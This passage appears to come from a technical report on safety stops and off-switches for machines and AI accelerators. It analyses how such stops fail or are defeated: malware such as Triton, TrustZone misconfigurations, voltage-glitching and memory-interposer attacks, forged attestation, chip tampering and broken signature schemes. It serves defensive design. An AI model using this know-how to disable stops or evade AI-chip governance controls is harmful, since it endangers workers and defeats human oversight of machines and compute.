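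Two assumptions about separation had failed. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the plant had connected its safety system to the operations network, against standard practice. Somebody had also left the controller's physical key switch set to "PROGRAM". According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), the malware could install itself only in that position. Software cannot turn a key, so the correct setting would have blocked the installation. Correcting the setting after installation would not have helped, because the firmware enforced the setting and the malware had altered the firmware.

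The attack took a lot of preparation. Trend Micro thinks the attackers must have studied a controller of the same type, and did not consider the malware easy to use against other targets. SecurityWeek, citing FireEye's analysis, reports that the same group spent nearly a year in one victim's network before reaching the safety workstation. A state could sustain that much effort more easily than a criminal could.

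A controller version that Schneider Electric released in June 2018 fixed the flaw, but the FBI found older versions still in use almost four years later. The FBI advises plants to put safety systems on isolated networks, never to connect their engineering workstations to any other network, and to display an alarm whenever a key is in the "PROGRAM" position. If other systems need the safety system's readings, a one-way gateway can send them out while blocking incoming commands.

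Industrial Cyber Brief's *CyberAv3ngers now target safety controls on exposed controllers* (2026) summarises research by the security team Unit 42 on a group that used to deface operators' screens and now manipulates safety controls. The group targets controllers that water and energy companies in the United States and Britain have left reachable from the internet, which gives it a much easier route than the one the Triton attackers took.

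### A watchdog inside the processor it watches

CIDER's timer ran on a microcontroller of its own. *Lazarus*, described in *The Lazarus Effect* (2020), saves that cost by moving the authenticated watchdog timer into the TrustZone area of the processor that runs the untrusted software. It combines protected code with an ordinary hardware watchdog:

1. The hardware watchdog counts down for at most a few minutes.
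2. Shortly before it would reset the device, it interrupts the processor and starts the protected code.
3. The protected code lowers a counter by one and reloads the watchdog, unless the counter has run out.
4. A signed ticket from the owner's server sets the counter to a higher value.
5. Without a ticket the counter runs out, the protected code no longer reloads the watchdog, and the device resets.

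For a ten-minute limit and a one-minute watchdog, the counter starts at ten. This arrangement suits a stop because, if something keeps the protected code from running, nothing reloads the watchdog and the reset comes sooner.

The prototype ran on the LPC55S69, a cheap microcontroller from the chip maker NXP. Fetching a ticket every minute took 0.8 per cent of the processor's time, and booting with a valid ticket took about 1.4 seconds longer than without Lazarus. This overhead is small, but sharing the processor caused problems that a separate timer would have avoided.

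Malware could have postponed the reset indefinitely by putting the device to sleep, because the watchdog's clock can stop in the chip's deeper sleep modes. Lazarus therefore lets only protected code control the power modes, and that code rejects every request for deep sleep. This probably shortens battery life for devices that spend most of their time asleep.

Storage needed similar protection because malware can wear out flash memory within minutes by writing to it constantly. Lazarus passes all writes through protected code that limits their number. The Wi-Fi chip was harder to protect because it runs its own firmware. The team disabled the chip's update interface by fixing the voltage on one pin and treated the chip as incorruptible, although other researchers had compromised the same model before. An attacker who took over this chip could cut the device off from its owner. As with CIDER,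 this would prevent a repair but not a stop.

Anyone who uses Lazarus in a new product has to repeat this analysis for every component that software could misuse. The method is sound, but it depends on the designer's knowledge of the chip. *The Lazarus Effect* assumes, for example, that no attacker can alter code in read-only memory. In 2021 engineers at Oxide Computer discovered that the LPC55S69 contains an undocumented circuit for temporarily patching its read-only memory. No designer working from the manual could have listed that circuit, though the finding doesn't establish that an attacker could defeat Lazarus.

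The protected code must also be free of exploitable flaws. *On Runtime Software Security of TrustZone-M based IoT Devices* (2020) demonstrates five kinds of software attack on another microcontroller with the same type of protected area. One kind goes through the functions in that area that ordinary software may call, and Lazarus uses such functions to control storage, power and the watchdog. Lazarus's functions accept only short, simple requests, which makes a flaw less likely. Still, the trusted base is about 16,000 lines of code, including some library code the prototype does not use.

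*Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) concludes that neither system gives the unconditional recovery its designers promised. It identifies two problems with very different consequences for a stop.

Attackers can easily make a device unavailable by manipulating its tickets. This is a serious failure for an owner who wants the device to work, but it is mostly a false stop for somebody standing beside the robot arm, as long as the reset leaves the relay open.

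The other problem is worse because an attacker who exploits a weakness in the trusted firmware could both make the device unavailable and prevent the recovery mechanism from working. The paper calls this weakness "potential", so it is a reason to doubt that trusted code is flawless, but it does not prove that the code on a particular product is flawed. A timer on separate hardware could still expire, although the code that runs after the reset would remain suspect.

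The paper also proposes a remedy that runs on the same hardware as Lazarus. When tickets stop arriving, the device first checks whether the cause is a network fault or an attack on its software. During an attack, it can run a minimal program that keeps it usable. Under a network attack, the remedy raised availability from 1.66 per cent to 99.95 per cent, or from 24 minutes a day to nearly the whole day. The higher figure includes time spent running the minimal program. Higher availability helps a traffic light, but it would make the robot arm safer only if the minimal program kept the arm still.

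### One setting that opens the protected memory

Larger processors have more shared parts and more software with access to them. In *Advanced System Resiliency Based on Virtualization Techniques for IoT Devices*, Röckl, Protsenko and colleagues (2021) put an authenticated watchdog timer inside the TrustZone operating system OP-TEE. This let several companies share one device and each recover its own part. The trusted software came to about 600,000 lines of code, and Röckl and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker compromises it, nobody can recover the device remotely.

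The timer shares that protected area with other trusted programs. *ReZone* (2022) explains that an attacker who exploits a flaw in one of these programs, and then a flaw in the trusted operating system, controls everything in the area and the ordinary system outside it. The trusted operating system has more power than it needs, so a flaw in a payment program, for example, could be the first step towards reaching the stop.

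An attacker may not even need a flaw in a program if somebody has configured the hardware wrongly. In June 2026 engineers at the Austrian company sigma star tested whether Linux could read OP-TEE's memory on NXP's i.MX 8M, a family of processors for embedded devices. It could. sigma star's *TrustZone Intermezzo* (2026) traces this to two separate causes:

- Older versions of OP-TEE did not switch on the circuit that guards their memory on these chips.
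- With the guard on, a second address could still lead to the same memory. The guard did not recognise it as protected, because the start-up program had relaxed a general setting so that some USB controllers would work.

It was wrong to assume that each component could rely on the others not to interfere with the guard. An attacker needed control of Linux but no special equipment. Röckl and colleagues built their prototype with OP-TEE on a board from the same chip family, so their timer may also have been exposed, depending on how they configured it.

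The developers then disagreed about who should fix the problem. Li (2026), of NXP, wrote in *TZASC misconfiguration on i.mx8m* that the start-up program could not simply restore the strict setting without breaking other software, and that OP-TEE should set the guard itself. sigma star thinks this would cover up the real mistake. According to OP-TEE's documentation, the project leaves several such settings open by default because no single secure configuration suits every customer. A manufacturer who assumes that somebody else has closed the setting ends up with an unprotected stop.

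WithSecure's *OP-TEE TrustZone bypass at wakeup on NXP i.MX6UL* (2021) reports an earlier failure of this kind. On an older NXP chip, Linux could go to sleep as ordinary software and wake up with the privileges of the protected side, through the shared circuit that controls sleep and waking. The OP-TEE project responded with better documentation instead of a fix. WithSecure's *OP-TEE TrustZone bypass on multiple NXP i.MX models* describes a related problem, in which missing settings let ordinary software read and write protected memory on several more chips.

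These cases all involve one trusted operating system and one manufacturer's chips, so they don't give a failure rate for TrustZone in general. But they weaken any safety case that relies on TrustZone without tests of its configuration on the actual product.

### Faults that software can cause in hardware

A processor calculates correctly only within a certain range of voltages and clock speeds. Software normally adjusts both to save energy. If it sets them outside that range, circuits start to produce errors, including circuits whose memory the software cannot access.

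Researchers at Columbia University demonstrated this in 2017 with CLKSCREW, an attack on a Nexus 6 phone. They used only the phone's energy management to cause errors in TrustZone, the protected side of the system. The errors revealed a secret key and made TrustZone accept code it should have rejected. The attack required control of the phone's operating system but no physical access to the phone. The companies concerned confirmed the problem and began working on fixes.

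Plundervolt, which researchers in Birmingham, Graz and Leuven published in December 2019, was a similar attack on Intel SGX. Software with full control of the operating system lowered the processor's voltage until protected calculations went wrong, and the researchers recovered cryptographic keys from the errors. Intel issued updates that let the start-up firmware lock the voltage control, and it changed attestation so that a remote verifier can tell whether the control is locked. Owners who had lowered the voltage to save power now have to choose between that and SGX's protection.

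Both attacks showed that isolated code can run incorrectly even when nobody else can read or change it. Neither targeted a stop, but a stop that checks signatures is exposed to the same kind of error, because one wrong comparison could make it accept an invalid ticket. This is why Ringmaster requires a processor that prevents Linux from controlling voltage and clock speed, and why RT-TEE blocked clock speed changes during critical tasks.

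A timer with its own oscillator and voltage regulator avoids the problem, as long as the upper software cannot adjust either of them. If the stop has to share the main processor, the chip should enforce clock and voltage limits that no software can change. Locking the software's controls does not prevent faults that someone causes with equipment attached to the device.

### Hard-wired, programmable and wireless stops

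The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allowed only hard-wired electromechanical components in emergency stops that cut the power immediately. These stops could not depend on electronic logic or a communication network. Later editions accept programmable electronics that meet functional-safety standards, because builders wanted stops that could halt one section of a production line or slow a heavy load before cutting its power.

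In a programmable stop, a safety controller reads the button and decides which relays to open. It normally has redundant processors that check each other, so it handles random faults well. But engineers load its program from a maintenance computer, as they did at the plant that Triton attacked. Some robots have brakes that respond to electronic signals, and Feng and colleagues warn that an attacker who manipulates such signals could keep the brakes from engaging in time.

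Networked stops often send messages through equipment that does not have to be trusted. The safety protocol adds a sequence number, a time limit and a checksum to each message, and the receiver stops the machine if any of these checks fails. This detects lost, delayed and damaged messages, but most of these protocols were not designed to detect deliberate forgery and rely on other measures to keep attackers off the network. Stajano and Anderson described this weakness when they compared checksums with cryptographic hashes.

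A wireless stop has the same weakness if its messages lack cryptographic protection. A worker may also try to stop a machine by pressing the red button on a handheld unit that is switched off or paired with a different machine.

| | Hard-wired | Programmable | Wireless |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the upper software can reach | Nothing, if the wire runs directly to the relay | Possibly the safety controller, through a network or maintenance computer | The radio messages, if they pass through ordinary equipment |
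| After a broken connection | Stops, if the circuit needs current | Stops, if the builder programs it to | Stops after a time limit |
| Easiest way to defeat it on site | Bridging the contacts | Changing the program | Taking the unit away or jamming a stop on command |
| Can slow the machine first | Only with added timing relays | Yes | Yes, through the controller |

Feng and colleagues recommend protecting the whole chain but report no experiment comparing the three types under attack. The argument for a wired button is that it has so few connections that an engineer can inspect them all. However, an operator in another building cannot use it.

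The types also work well together. A programmable controller can handle the robot arm's everyday stops, while a button directly cuts the supply to a second relay. The second relay helps because its separate signal bypasses both the controller and the upper software.

### What machine-safety rules require

Safety standards were developed for accidental failures. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires the function to take priority over all others and to reach at least performance level c, which allows fewer than three dangerous failures in a million hours of operation. That rate covers failures from worn contacts and faulty components, so a stop can meet it while running software that an attacker could change in minutes.

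The European Union's machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, brings attackers into the law. It requires control systems to withstand, where the circumstances and risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. Its rules on corruption contain several more specific duties:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
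- Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
- Hardware that carries signals to safety-critical software needs the same protection.
- The machine must record interventions in that software and hardware, whether legitimate or not.

This goes well beyond the directive it replaces, which covered faults and foreseeable human error. A builder who connected a stop to the operations network and left it unprotected, as happened at the Triton plant, would struggle to comply. However, keeping the required records makes tampering evident but does not stop the machine.

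The regulation doesn't require a hard-wired stop, or one that still works after an attacker has taken over all the software above it. Its demands depend largely on the meaning of "adequately" protected and "reasonably foreseeable". After Triton, an attack through a maintenance computer is clearly foreseeable, but an attack through a second address that leads to the same memory is less obviously so. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, also added cybersecurity requirements as far as they affect safety.

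### Why two channels are not a million times safer

Builders often fit two independent channels so that the stop still works if one fails. If each channel fails once in every 1,000 times the stop has to act, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times.

Some failures affect both channels, however. A lightning strike may destroy both circuits, or both may contain the same programming error. Let p be the failure probability of one channel and β the share of its failures that also hit the other. The probability that both fail is then

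βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.0000009. The total is about one in 20,000, some 50 times worse than one in a million. A third channel of the same type would hardly improve it if the shared failures hit all three, because the first term would stay the same.

The scoring method for β in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 usually gives values between about 0.5 and 10 per cent. Designers reduce β by using different components and running the cables along different routes. To reach two in a million with these channels, they would need a β of about 0.1 per cent.

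All these numbers describe failures that happen by chance. An attacker who finds a flaw that both channels share will use it on both, so for that attack β is effectively 100 per cent. The attacker can also choose when the demand occurs, by disabling the stop and then driving the arm towards a worker.

Suppose such an attack is behind a fraction a of all demands. The probability that the stop fails becomes roughly

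a + (1 − a) × 0.00005

If *a* is one in 10,000, the stop fails about once in 6,600 demands, and adding ten more channels with the same flaw would barely change that. Nobody can estimate *a* from past records, because it may be zero for years and then rise on every machine of the same model in the week after somebody discovers the flaw.

Using different designs for the two channels can prevent one attack from defeating both. If one channel runs software and the other is a wire, a software flaw defeats only the first. Two programmable channels from different manufacturers offer less protection, because they may use the same cryptographic library or receive their programs from the same maintenance computer.

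### Tests that would show separation

An engineer who claims that the arm's stop is separate can put the claim to the test in several ways:

1. **Connections.** List everything that can write to the stop's memory, reset it, supply its power or clock, send it messages or operate its output. For each entry, explain why no misuse can keep the relay closed.
2. **Hostile software.** Give the testers full control of the operating system and let them try to change the stop's program, settings and memory.
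3. **Power and clock.** Trigger the stop in every sleep mode and at every voltage and clock speed that software can select. The relay has to open within T each time.
4. **Loss of the rest.** Switch off the main processor, the network and the update server in turn, and press the button after each.
5. **Maintenance access.** Lend the testers an engineer's computer and passwords, with the key switch in its normal position. They should be unable to alter the stop.

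The hostile-software test is easy to get wrong. When the sigma star engineers first tried to read OP-TEE's memory, Linux blocked the request before it reached the guard. An attacker in control of Linux could have removed that block. The engineers found that the guard was off only after they disabled Linux's own protections. The test therefore has to run with the upper software doing what an attacker would make it do.

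The measurements should come from an instrument outside the machine, because the machine's own log passes through the software under test. The Lazarus team timed the device's boots with a second microcontroller connected to one of its pins.

A change to firmware or configuration can undo any of these results, as the relaxed setting in the start-up program did on the i.MX 8M, so builders have to repeat the tests after every change. WithSecure advises builders to treat every platform that OP-TEE supports as insecure until they have tested their own platform.

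One failed test disproves separation, but a pass shows it only for the connections on the tester's list. For a button wired to a relay, that list fits on a page, and an inspector can follow each wire by hand. For a timer inside a shared processor, the tester has to compile the list from a manual of several thousand pages, and the list would still omit the undocumented circuit in the LPC55S69.

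## Whether the hardware holds against physical access, suppliers and broken cryptography

Even if no program can reach the robot arm's stop, its safety case still depends on the assumptions that the chip in the cabinet behaves as designed and that only the operator can sign a permission to continue. A person with tools can make the chip misbehave, a supplier can deliver a different chip, and a mathematical discovery can let other people forge the operator's signature. Designers of small stops mostly exclude these threats by assumption, and sceptics expect a well-made stop to fail through one of them.

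### The price of opening the case

A server processor encrypts whatever a trusted execution environment stores in main memory, because the memory sits on separate modules that anyone who opens the case can touch. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on this encryption: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

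Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and simple soldering irons. WireTap's equipment cost about the same, and the Battering RAM team put the cost of its board at about $50. The WireTap attack took under 45 minutes on older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail took about 15 minutes on the newer DDR5, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

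The encryption failed because it is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so somebody watching the connection can recognise repeated values. Intel's older protection for desktop processors did not have this weakness, but it covered only 512 megabytes, and Intel dropped it in order to cover a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Battering RAM exploits the same property by making several addresses lead to one place in memory.

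Chuang and colleagues extracted the key an Intel server uses to sign its attestation reports. With it they could sign a report that any machine was running protected software, and the report passed at Intel's highest level of trust. They also ran AI workloads without protection and still passed the attestation check by presenting an attestation from an Nvidia accelerator in a different computer as their own. On AMD's latest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected program.

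Neither Intel nor AMD plans a repair. Intel (2025) said the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption in existing processors, so those processors will always have the weakness.

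The remaining defence is to keep attackers away from the machine. Intel suggests that owners use their platform certificates to show which machines they control, and some services now check that a processor is in a known data centre. The Ritual engineer thinks this is reasonable for most purposes. An outsider would have to carry the equipment past armed guards and biometric locks, install it on a running server and get out again, probably leaving witnesses. But the guards work for the data centre, so they offer no protection when a regulator suspects the owner of the chips.

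### What a leaked key does to a stop

None of these teams attacked a stop. Whether a leak disables one depends on what the stop needed the secret for.

| What the attacker gains | How the stop uses it | Effect on the stop |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the relay program's memory | It doesn't | The program still opens the relay |
| A key that signs attestation reports | The operator's server renews permission only for approved firmware | The server renews permission for compromised firmware until somebody notices by other means |
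| The key that signs renewals | The timer accepts whatever the key has signed | The attacker can keep the machine running |
| The power to restore old memory contents | The allowance lies in main memory | Used-up permission becomes valid again |

The last row is an inference from a remark by Chuang and colleagues that server processors no longer protect their encrypted memory against replay, in which an attacker returns old data in place of current data. CIDER's timer and Petrie's security blocks keep their counters inside a chip, where an interposer on the memory modules cannot reach them.

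These attacks hardly matter for the factory arm, because anyone who can open the cabinet and attach an interposer can bridge the relay with a wire in less time. The attacks matter much more for AI chips, whose owner may be the adversary. A regulator who relied on attestation to learn what a data centre was computing could receive a genuine report from the wrong machine, although a licence counter inside the accelerator would still run out.

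Attackers can cause some faults in accelerators without physical access. Rowhammer is a weakness of dense memory chips in which software reads one row of cells so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. *GPUBreach* (2026) used it to gain extra privileges on graphics processors, and *GPUThor* (2026) extended such attacks to processors with error-correcting memory, which should repair isolated flips. An off-switch in driver software, or one that keeps its allowance in the accelerator's main memory, would have to withstand these attacks. Rowhammer does not affect a counter built from ordinary logic circuits, because those circuits store bits differently.

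### Whether thousands of blocks make an attack too expensive

A small company could afford to extract one key from one chip. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) estimates that extracting a private key from a TPM security chip costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. *Wie knackt ein Laser den Secure Boot des RP2350?* (Dobler, September 2026) reports that researchers used a laser to read a 128-bit key from a locked RP2350, a cheap microcontroller.

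Each security block in Petrie's main design contains only a public key, so the blocks hold no secret key to steal. An attacker has to alter the blocks or make them miscalculate. Petrie argues that having thousands of blocks makes both impractical.

The argument is convincing for attacks that alter the chip. The usual tool is a focused ion beam, which cuts and rejoins connections on a chip. According to Petrie, the smallest features of a modern accelerator are too fine for most of these machines to resolve, and a designer can place the security circuits beside the logic they control, so that a slip ruins the chip. Even if an expert needed only ten minutes per block, altering the 10,000 blocks on one chip would occupy a machine for 69 days, and unlocking 10,000 chips would take 1,900 machine-years. Petrie's attacker has a budget of $1 billion, which allows $100,000 per chip, or $10 per block.

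Miscalculation is another matter. A laser pulse or a brief disturbance of the supply voltage can make a circuit skip a check, and a failed attempt usually leaves the chip intact. The probability qⁿ for defeating all the blocks assumes a single attempt at each one, which is fair for an edit that may destroy the chip but not for a fault the attacker can try again. Suppose each disturbance gives any one block an unearned allowance with probability q, independently of the others, and the block keeps the allowance. The number of disturbances before all n blocks have one is then about

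(ln n + 0.58) / q

With q = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this comes to about 980 disturbances. At one per second, the chip would be unlocked in about 16 minutes, even though the chance of defeating all the blocks on the first attempt is practically zero.

Petrie proposes an essential safeguard, a detector in each block that resets the allowance when it senses a disturbance. If the detector reacts to half of all attempts, a block gains an allowance one time in a hundred and loses it one time in two. Only about two per cent of the blocks then have one at any moment, so the attacker never has allowances in all of them at once. Petrie also wants the blocks to run their checks at random times, so that one well-timed pulse can't hit many of them together. The detectors bring back the problem Anderson and Kuhn found in smartcards, where an oversensitive sensor reacted to ordinary fluctuations. On an accelerator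 with 10,000 detectors, a false alarm in any one of them could stop legitimate work.

All of these results are calculated, since nobody has a finished chip to attack. The most useful measurement would be how often neighbouring blocks fail together, since they share a power supply and a clock. A laboratory could measure this with a few hundred blocks on a programmable chip, long before anyone builds the design into an accelerator.

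### A chip that differs from its design

A stop circuit passes through design software, a mask maker, a factory and a packaging plant before it reaches the cabinet, and it may contain parts the designer bought from other companies. At any of these stages, somebody could add a few gates that hold the relay closed whenever a particular 64-bit number arrives. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the change, because trying every possible number would take 585 years at a billion a second.

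A proof about a chip's design does not protect against changes made during manufacture. GAROTA's guarantee, for example, covers a chip only if the factory built the circuit that was verified with the model checker.

Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. If a fraction p of the chips has been altered and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

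1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. In a production run of a million chips, one per cent is 10,000, the number Petrie wants to stop an attacker from obtaining. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 300 destroyed chips would cost $9 million, only 0.03 per cent of the value of the run.

The result gets worse quickly if the attacker alters fewer chips, or alters them in a way that inspectors often overlook.

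| Share of chips altered | Chance that an inspector recognises an altered chip | Chance that 300 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 3% |
| All of them | 0%, if inspectors only compare chips with one another | 0% |

An attacker targeting one data centre might alter only the hundred chips going there (the fourth row). Inspectors therefore have to sample each delivery as well as the factory's output, and they have to sample deliveries after the last point at which somebody could swap the chips.

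The last row is the more serious limit. If the factory adds the extra gates to every chip, all 300 photographs look the same, so the inspectors need an independent reference, normally the layout in the design files. If the attacker changed those files, the photographs also match the reference. Somebody then has to read the design and understand what every part is for, which is feasible for a single security block but much harder for a whole accelerator.

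Photographs can also miss a change that doesn't alter the circuit's shape. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that altering only the chemical treatment of a few transistors could weaken a random number generator without moving any wires. Such a change would be enough to defeat a security block, because a generator that repeats its nonces lets the owner reuse old licences. Other researchers later showed that an electron microscope can reveal these alterations, so detecting them requires better equipment and slower inspection.

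A supplier may be able to do harm without altering anything. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the processors they sell, and that a government could secretly order them to hand the keys over. The essay calls this speculative. Such an order would not affect stops that need no secret, like a wired button.

The factory has simpler options than the owner of an accelerator. A builder can buy relays from two manufacturers through ordinary shops, connect them in series, and open one of each to inspect it. An attacker would then have to corrupt both manufacturers without knowing which customers build robot arms.

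### What happens to signed permissions when a signature scheme falls

CIDER's timer and Petrie's main design both check signatures with a public key. Anyone who finds a practical way to calculate the private key from the public key can sign permissions that every chip using that public key will accept.

This would be worse for a stop than any of the physical attacks, because it would work from a distance, leave no marks, and defeat 10,000 blocks as easily as one. Like a stolen key, it would also let the attacker keep a default-off machine running after the operator has refused permission.

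A very expensive break becomes worthwhile when its cost is spread over many chips. Suppose it takes $100 million in computing time to recover one private key. That is far too much to spend on stealing a bank customer's password, but an attacker with 10,000 locked accelerators would pay only $10,000 per chip. The total would be a tenth of the budget of Petrie's billion-dollar project. Petrie recommends separate keys for different batches as a precaution against theft, and they help here too. With a hundred batches, an attacker who cannot reuse work from one key on the next would have to spend $10 billion to break them all.

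Until recently, the main fear was that a future quantum computer could break both of today's common families of signatures, RSA and elliptic curves. In 2026, the new developments came from AI models looking for mathematical shortcuts.

On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the grid-like structures behind the new post-quantum standards. The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices much faster than expected as the lattices get larger. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, finds that it poses no practical danger to ML-DSA, the United States standard for lattice signatures. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest version. Older attacks need much less computation, and they are hopeless too. CIRG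 nevertheless expects somebody to improve the algorithm soon. It advises users to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level their systems can handle, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics.

*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July an Anthropic model broke HAWK-256, a weaker related lattice scheme that was a candidate for standardisation. The model recovered working equivalents of two private keys in a few hours on a single server. No product used the scheme, but if a chip designer had chosen HAWK early and built it permanently into the hardware, anyone could now unlock the stop.

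The more urgent problem is with cryptography that products already use. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some deployed systems but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Neither statement names an algorithm.

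Outside experts have tried to work out which one it is. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the National Security Agency (NSA) tells operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves but accepts larger curves and RSA for now. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, concludes that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than anyone thought, and that the attack needs no quantum computer. Garrett draws a similar conclusion because the Chrome browser will soon reject the 256-bit curve P-256, but not 2,048-bit RSA keys, in certificates used to verify other certificates.

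Petersson (2026) reports in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier first read the news as "almost certainly not a break that exposes operational systems", then added that a reliable source had called P-256 broken. However, Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance doesn't describe any of these algorithms as broken, and that none of them had been approved for the most sensitive government systems. The inference about 256-bit curves is strong but unconfirmed, and no outsider has published what a break would cost.

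The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, has added little. On 3 December it said that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up the transition (NIST, 2026). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that this confidence seems to refer only to the published lattice work. The two companies' joint statement partly answers this objection by saying that the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect those standards either. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' cryptographic research and proposed a "first look" at future findings. If the report is correct, people who build safety stops may learn about the next weakness later than they did about this one.

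### Keys that nobody can change

A website can replace its certificate within days, but safety stops take longer to change, and some cannot be changed at all. Each of Petrie's blocks has a permanent public key and a circuit that can check only one kind of signature. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, an elliptic curve scheme. If such blocks used a 256-bit curve and Valsorda is right, the only repair would be to replace the chip.

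Long-lived keys are common elsewhere too. In *Where else does P-256 live?*, Hurst (2026) found that 16 of the 19 root keys behind American caller identification use P-256, and that all 16 expire in 2035 or later. Garrett says that most TPM chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, and worries that RSA signing is slow. Slow signing matters less for a stop, because the timer only has to check signatures, perhaps once an hour, and checking an RSA signature takes far less work than making one. An operator with such a chip could probably switch to RSA as a stopgap without noticing any delay.

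NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) recommends designing hardware and firmware so that owners can replace an algorithm without interrupting operations. For a safety stop, this advice conflicts with the rule that nobody should be able to alter the stop. An update channel that can install a better signature scheme can also install one that accepts any signature. If the channel itself relies on a broken signature scheme, an attacker may use it to install such a scheme before the owner can install a better one.

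Requiring two signatures avoids the conflict. If the timer accepts a ticket only when an elliptic curve signature and a post-quantum signature are both valid, a forger has to break both schemes. Petrie's chips could get the same effect by mixing blocks. If 9,000 of the 10,000 blocks used elliptic curves and the rest used lattices, shared secret keys, or the variant with no cryptography, an attacker who needed all 10,000 would gain little from unlocking the 9,000. This is the best argument so far for building several designs into one chip, provided that software cannot avoid the other 1,000 blocks by running its work on the 9,000.

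Hash-based signatures are another good choice for the arm's timer. They depend only on a hash function, which the reported weaknesses do not seem to affect. But each key can sign only a fixed number of messages. A common size allows 2²⁰, or about a million. That would last 120 years at one ticket an hour, but only six days for an arm that needs two renewals every second.

The simplest stops check no signatures, so none of the year's discoveries weakens them. They include a wired button, a grenade timer, a scheduled restart and GAROTA with a sensor as its trigger.

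### How AI changes attack and proof

People are also finding flaws faster outside cryptography. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a mistake from 2008 in EDK II, the open-source code most manufacturers use to build the firmware that starts a computer. Google's AI tools found it in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in September by reading the code.

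The flaw is in the code that loads an operating system over the network. An attacker who can reach a machine during this loading needs no password, and Google's engineers used the flaw in a laboratory to start unsigned software with secure boot switched on. This undermines any stop that relies on secure boot to guarantee which program runs after a reset. Xu and colleagues had foreseen the danger in CIDER, which runs the networking code as an untrusted program with the latches locked, whereas EDK II runs it with the full powers of the firmware.

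Anthropic's model also helped defenders by writing a repair, tests for it and versions for older releases. But the repair reaches servers only as each manufacturer issues new firmware for each server model, and nobody had been responsible for maintaining this part of the code since mid-2023. AI has sped up the search for flaws much more than the delivery of repairs, and repairs can't be delivered to a fixed circuit at all.

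AI can also help defenders prove that no flaw exists. The best-known proof of this kind is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs apart. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. The proof took about 20 person-years, or one for every 435 lines. At that rate, it would take about 64 person-years to verify the 28,000-line operating system beneath Ringmaster and about 53 to verify CIDER's 23,000 trusted lines, which explains why neither has a complete proof.

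If AI reduced this effort tenfold, both would become affordable for a manufacturer. There is some reason to expect this, because an AI model produced the lattice results, with proofs that a computer checked step by step. A kernel needs a different sort of proof, long and full of special cases, so the success in mathematics is encouraging but does not show how much a kernel proof would cost.

Even a free proof has premises. In outline, the theorem about seL4 is

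M → (the kernel does only what its specification allows)

where M describes the machine. The original version assumed a correct compiler, correct start-up code, several hundred lines of correct assembly language, and a processor that follows its manual. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the compiler from the list. The processor is still on it.

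In M, memory is a row of cells, each with its own address, that keep their values until a program writes to them. Rowhammer changes cells that no program has written to. Battering RAM gives one cell several addresses, as the misconfigured i.MX 8M chips did without an attacker. CLKSCREW made a processor produce wrong results. In each case the theorem is still true, but M is false, so the kernel may do anything. The theorem also sets no deadline, like GAROTA's guaranteed trigger. Researchers have calculated a worst-case response time for seL4 on one Arm processor, but that figure depends on the chip's timing.

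AI may help with M too, by comparing a processor's hardware description with its manual. But it cannot tell from the description whether the factory added something to the chip, or whether somebody will later attach a board to the memory.

The benefit of easier proofs depends on how much code a stop has to trust. Checking GAROTA's circuit took only seconds, so easier proofs would help it little. Systems with tens of thousands of trusted lines stand to gain most, because their code is large enough for testers to miss a flaw but small enough to verify. Designs that trust Linux, with nearly 40 million lines, gain least. At seL4's rate, a proof would take 92,000 person-years, and even a thousandfold reduction would leave 92, while an attacker's AI needs to find only one mistake.
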